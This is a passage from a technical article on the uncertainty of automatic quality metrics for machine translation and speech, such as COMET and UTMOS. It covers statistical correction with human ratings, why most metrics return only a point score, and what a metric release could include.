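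With a poor metric, the differences between its scores and the human ratings can vary more than the ratings do, and the correction gives a wider interval than the ratings alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying the metric's scores by a weight estimated from the data. For a useless metric the weight is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the average of the human ratings.

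Gao and colleagues apply this version to the difference between two translation systems. In their tests, the corrected intervals for GEMBA had close to 95 per cent coverage and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. When the unrated set is large, the share of human ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the human and metric score differences on the same sentences. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves about 25 per cent of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9 per cent.

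They recommend rating both systems on the same sentences, because using different sentences raised the variance by an average of 11 to 167 per cent, depending on the dataset. In their simulations, the usual significance test could produce too many false positives when there were few ratings, so they offer a permutation test as an alternative.

The savings may be modest. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reports that a similar method reduced costs by only 7 to 13 per cent for summarisation and question answering. It also proves that no unbiased method could do better with the same metrics and ratings. Better metrics should save more, but a developer still needs some ratings for every new system.

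### When item-level uncertainty still matters

A developer who needs only a system's average score, and can have a random sample of its clips rated, doesn't need an error bar for each clip. The corrected interval is valid even if nobody knows which clips the metric scored badly. But a developer who has to accept or reject individual clips still needs an uncertainty estimate for each one. In the example, the corrected average is accurate to within 0.07, but a single clip's corrected score is still typically off by 0.5.

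Item-level uncertainty can also make the correction more precise by helping to choose which clips people rate. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each clip a probability π of being rated, in proportion to the metric's estimated error on it. They obtain those estimates by direct error prediction. The corrected average is then the average over all clips of

metric score + (human − metric) / π

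with the second term included only for rated clips. Dividing by π makes up for the uneven sampling. Every clip on which the metric could be wrong needs some chance of selection, so a developer can't simply rate the most uncertain clips and apply the correction to the rest.

Suppose a developer can afford human ratings for 200 of 1,000 clips and wants the average rating for all 1,000. The metric is typically off by 0.2 on 800 easy clips and by 1.0 on the 200 hard ones. If the developer chooses clips at random, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.030. With accurate uncertainty estimates, the developer could instead choose about 11 per cent of the easy clips and 56 per cent of the hard ones, and the standard error would fall to 0.020. Random selection would need about 358 rated clips to match that.

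If the estimates were instead high for 200 of the easy clips, the standard error would rise to 0.042, worse than with random selection. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also warns that poor uncertainty scores can lead to noisy averages and wide intervals. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this by learning from data which rule for turning uncertainty scores into sampling probabilities gives the lowest variance.

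## Why most published metrics give only a number

A developer needs an error estimate for each clip to choose which clips people should rate, but most published metrics don't supply one. In 2021, Glushkova and colleagues wrote that all the recent neural translation metrics gave only point estimates. Elelu and colleagues say the same of most speech predictors, and Yang and colleagues add that researchers still rarely examine the problem. All three papers argue for uncertainty estimates, but none counts the metrics that lack them.

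### What ten metrics return

The table covers ten well-known metrics. They are a sample, so they can't show what share of all published metrics report uncertainty.

| Metric | What it returns for one item | Uncertainty of the score |
|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | Scores for speech, background and overall quality | None |
| NISQA | Scores for overall quality and four aspects, such as noisiness | None |
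| UTMOS | One score | None |
| UTMOSv2 | One score | None |
| SCOREQ | One score, with or without a reference recording | None |
| Distill-MOS | One score | None |
| BLEURT | One score | None |
| COMET | One score | Optional variance from dropout in version 1.1.2 |
| xCOMET | One score and error spans, each with a severity and a confidence | None |
| MetricX | One score | None |

xCOMET returns a confidence for each error it marks, not for its overall score. In an example from Rei and colleagues' instructions for the software, a Portuguese speaker asks whether something can arrive within 10 to 15 minutes, and the translation is "Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes?" xCOMET scores the translation 0.96 and marks "you send it for" as a minor error, with a confidence of 0.40. xTower, a companion model that writes explanations, describes the same phrase as a mistranslation. A user can't tell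 from xCOMET's output how far the 0.96 might be from a human rating.

*VERSA* (Shi, Shim and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that runs 65 metrics for speech, music and other audio, including five of the ten above. Roughly a dozen of the 65 were trained on human ratings. Most of the others compare recordings or count speech recognition errors. The paper lists each metric's range and whether a higher or lower value is better, but gives no uncertainty for any of them.

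### The exceptions and their reception

COMET is the most informative exception because its developers added uncertainty to software that many people already used. In version 1.1.2, users could request 30 dropout passes and get a variance for each segment, according to *High-quality Machine Translation Evaluation*, the instructions published by the translation company Unbabel. The instructions define a high value as low confidence but include no method for turning the variance into an interval. Zerva and Martins found that intervals taken directly from dropout are far too narrow, so a user could rank segments by this variance but couldn't safely treat it as an error bar.

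Unbabel left the option out of the instructions for version 2.0.2. It is also missing from Rei and colleagues' current instructions and from the command guide, Unbabel's *Running COMET*. The option may still be in the code, but a new user would be unlikely to find it.

Going back to version 1.1.2 is not a good solution, because scores differ between versions. Zouhar and colleagues used one 2022 model to score the same English to German translations and got 0.796 under version 1.1.2 and 0.837 under version 2.2.2. For English to Chinese, the older version gave the higher score, 0.911 against 0.862. On a scale of 0 to 100, these differences are four to five points, several times the gap at which people usually agree with COMET about which system is better.

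Unbabel doesn't explain the change. Disappointing results may have contributed, since dropout predicted errors worst of the methods Zerva and colleagues compared on direct assessments. Their better methods are in a separate research release, deep-spin's *uncertainties MT eval*, which extends version 1.0 of COMET. The main software therefore offered users the weakest method. In 2024, Zouhar and colleagues wrote that the use of confidence intervals "remains scarce", although researchers had shown how to build metrics that provide them.

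Speech metrics that predict a distribution have had a similar reception. VERSA includes two versions of DNSMOS but not DNSMOS Pro, the 2024 predictor that also estimates a variance, or DeePMOS, which had been available since 2023. A toolkit's choice of metrics is only a rough guide to what researchers use, and VERSA appeared too soon after DNSMOS Pro for that omission to mean much.

### Training and labels

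Developers seldom say why they leave out uncertainty estimates. Their practices for training, testing and releasing metrics are well documented, but any link between those practices and the omission is an inference.

The most direct cause is the training loss. A network trained to minimise squared or absolute error needs only one output, so it doesn't produce a variance. But this doesn't explain why developers choose such a loss. With an encoder that gives 768 features per clip, a second linear output would add 769 parameters to a network of about 95 million, and the deep-spin release already includes losses that train a variance output for COMET. Developers would have to retrain their existing metrics to add this output, whereas dropout can estimate uncertainty without retraining.

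Averaged labels are a weaker explanation. Developers can't use them to train a network to match the spread of listeners' ratings, but can still use heteroscedastic regression or direct error prediction. BVCC includes individual ratings, yet most predictors trained on it still return one number. Averaging may also give developers less reason to model disagreement, because they never see it. Zouhar and colleagues observe that nobody knows how the quality of human annotations affects trained metrics, and that researchers have given too little attention to training methods that allow for noise.

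Yang and colleagues offer another explanation, that MOS predictors handle uncertainty poorly mainly because their training data lack diversity and the models have limited ability to represent speech. These limits could make an uncertainty estimate inaccurate for unfamiliar speech, but they don't prevent a developer from providing one. Wang and colleagues' predictor has the same limits and still outputs a variance.

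### What competitions reward

Competition rules probably matter more, because they determine which improvements developers are recognized for. The AudioMOS Challenge 2025, which extended the VoiceMOS Challenge to music and other audio, kept system-level Spearman correlation as its main measure. Accurate error bars do not improve an entry's rank in either competition.

UTMOS shows how this can affect a release. Its competition entry was an ensemble, so it could have reported how much the members disagreed on each clip with almost no extra computation, but the competition scored only the combined prediction. The single network that most people use can't measure that disagreement.

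WMT's metrics task comes closer to rewarding a sense of uncertainty. For whole systems, the organisers adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. For each pair of systems, they calculate a p-value for the difference in human ratings and another for the difference in the metric's scores. The metric then earns

1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

If the p-values are 0.05 and 0.45, the metric gets 0.60 for that pair. A metric does best when its scores separate the two systems about as clearly as people's ratings do. But the p-value comes from how the scores vary across sentences, so adding an estimate of each score's likely error would not improve the metric's result.

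For single segments, the organisers choose a threshold for each metric and count score differences below it as ties. This is similar to giving every segment the same error bar, set by the organisers rather than the metric's developer.

Developers also promote their metrics with these results. When Unbabel (2023) announced version 2.0 of COMET, it reported correlations with human ratings in four domains and listed its competition results, including first place in WMT's quality estimation task. It didn't mention uncertainty. The announcement shows what Unbabel thought would persuade users, but not why the dropout option disappeared from the instructions.

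Competitions have given explanations more support. WMT's quality estimation task has scored word-level error labels since 2013 and error spans since 2023. In 2021, the Eval4NLP workshop ran a competition in which entrants identified the words responsible for a translation's low quality, and the organisers compared their answers with human annotations. In one track of the AudioMOS Challenge, entrants gave separate scores for four aspects of a clip, such as production quality and how enjoyable the content was.

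These competitions gave developers annotated data, a common measure and a ranking. Error spans are now part of COMET's main software, and Rei and colleagues list xCOMET and its written explanations among the software's main news. Competitions may not fully explain why error spans were adopted, since MQM annotators had already marked errors for other purposes and a highlighted word is easier to understand than a variance.

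Organisers could support uncertainty estimates in the same way by asking for a standard deviation with each score. If they ranked entries by the continuous ranked probability score, teams with only point estimates could still take part. This would also give the field the shared test it lacks.

### The cost of computing uncertainty

Computing time is a plausible reason to avoid dropout. Zouhar and colleagues report that COMET took 113 seconds to score their English to German test data on a GPU and 2,262 seconds on a CPU. If each dropout pass took as long as normal scoring, 30 passes would take about 57 minutes on the GPU and 19 hours on the CPU. Half precision cut the GPU time to 55 seconds without reducing accuracy, which would bring 30 passes down to about 28 minutes.

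Many users would accept that for a final evaluation but not for scoring every version of a system during development. Wang and colleagues' 25 passes need not take 25 times the computation, because their predictor applies dropout only after the encoder. A program could run the encoder once per clip and repeat only the small layers that follow it.

A variance output needs one pass and almost no extra computation, so computation doesn't explain why developers leave it out. Conformal intervals also take little computation. Elelu and colleagues trained each predictor in about two hours, and calibration added little more than the time to score another 497 clips.

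### Results tables and toolkits

Results tables often have one column for each metric, so a researcher who compares ten systems on six metrics already has 60 numbers to fit on the page. This probably discourages researchers from adding error bars, although nobody has tested this. Many authors leave out even basic details. Zouhar and colleagues examined 417 papers and found 50 that reported COMET scores without identifying the model.

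Researchers sometimes include uncertainty in the score. Zouhar and colleagues describe a method for using COMET with two reference translations. It runs the metric six times with the sentences in different positions, then multiplies the average score by (1 − σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the six scores. With an average of 0.80 and a σ of 0.05, the result is 0.76. A translation that scored 0.76 in all six runs would get the same result, so a reader can't distinguish a consistent score from a higher but less stable average. Reporting the average and σ separately would avoid this.

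Toolkits make single numbers convenient. VERSA has one program that scores the clips and another that combines the results into a report. If a developer added a variance to a metric, VERSA's maintainers would have to update both programs to handle it, and the second would need a new rule for combining the clips' error bars into one for the system. But toolkits could also spread uncertainty estimates quickly, since one change to VERSA's reports could make them available for every metric that supports them.

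### Confidence that stays inside the metric

Some metrics calculate a form of confidence and then discard it. *ARECHO* (2025) describes a model that predicts many properties of a speech clip, including the scores other metrics would give it. The model divides each numerical scale into intervals, treats each interval as a token, and predicts the properties one after another, so each prediction can take account of earlier ones.

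The model uses its confidence to guide this process:

1. For each property it has yet to predict, it finds the most probable value and that value's probability.
2. It also considers several other likely values and calculates the probability of the whole sequence with each one.
3. It keeps the most probable sequences and repeats the process for the remaining properties.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.97 to the clip being in English but only 0.40 to its most likely quality score, 3.6. It will tend to predict the language first and use it to predict the quality. If it still predicts 3.6, the user sees only that number, just as they would if its probability had been 0.95. The developers could report the probabilities of all the possible scores without additional passes through the model.

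Those probabilities wouldn't necessarily make good error bars. Where ARECHO has learned to imitate another metric, it can assign a high probability to that metric's score even when listeners would disagree with the score. Elelu and colleagues also warn that this kind of confidence can be too high on unfamiliar speech.

Their own predictor also calculates probabilities for a range of scores, but the training targets had the same width for every clip, so the spread of those probabilities does not estimate how much listeners disagree.

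### Guarantees that depend on the user's data

A developer can't guarantee an interval's coverage for every user. Someone who scores phone calls in another language, for example, can't rely on a half-width calculated from BVCC. A careful developer might publish no interval rather than one that many users will misapply.

The same objection applies to the score, however, because a predictor trained on BVCC may also give inaccurate scores for phone calls. Developers publish such predictors anyway. An interval published with a clear statement of where it was tested gives users more information than a score alone. The need for calibration is therefore a good reason to state an interval's limits instead of leaving the interval out.

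### What a release could contain

Developers who own their training ratings could make their metrics much easier to check by publishing each individual rating with an anonymous listener code. This requires no new methods, and a corpus the size of BVCC has only about 57,000 ratings, which fit in a small file. Other researchers could then estimate rating noise, train a network to match the spread of ratings, and separate the metric's error from noise in the labels.

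The metric could return a variance along with the score. The developer could make the variance optional so that existing programs still receive a single score by default. The documentation should say whether the variance describes one listener's rating or the average of a panel, and whether anyone has checked the variance against real errors.

A calibration script would let users adapt the intervals to their own material. They would supply human ratings and metric scores for the same clips, and the script would return the half-width for the coverage they want. It should not calculate a 95 per cent interval from fewer than 19 clips, and it should warn that even 19 give an unstable result. The developer could include the errors on a standard test set, clearly labelled as an example.

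The release should also state which kinds of material people rated for the training data. Rei and colleagues list about 100 languages that COMET covers, taken from the encoder's pretraining data, and warn that results for other languages are unreliable. The WMT direct assessments that Zouhar and colleagues tabulate cover only 22 languages. Breton, for example, is on COMET's list but has no ratings in that table, while Inuktitut has ratings but isn't on the list. A user needs both lists to judge whether the metric's training covered a language.

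The average rating for each language pair would be useful too. In the WMT data, these averages range from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such differences can influence a metric. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest-rated quarter of English to German translations from COMET's training data, its average score for the same test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A user who knew the training averages would be less likely to take a higher COMET score for one language pair as evidence that a system translates that pair better.

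Known failures belong in the release as well, preferably with examples that users can run. When Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET Ukrainian translations in place of Russian ones, the average score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797, while random Russian sentences scored 0.463. They also found that storing the model's numbers as 8-bit integers to save memory raised the average English-to-German score from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs that COMET ordered correctly fell from 88.5 to 38.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. A short test file with a few rated translations, an empty one and one in the wrong language would let users find some of these problems before they score their own systems.
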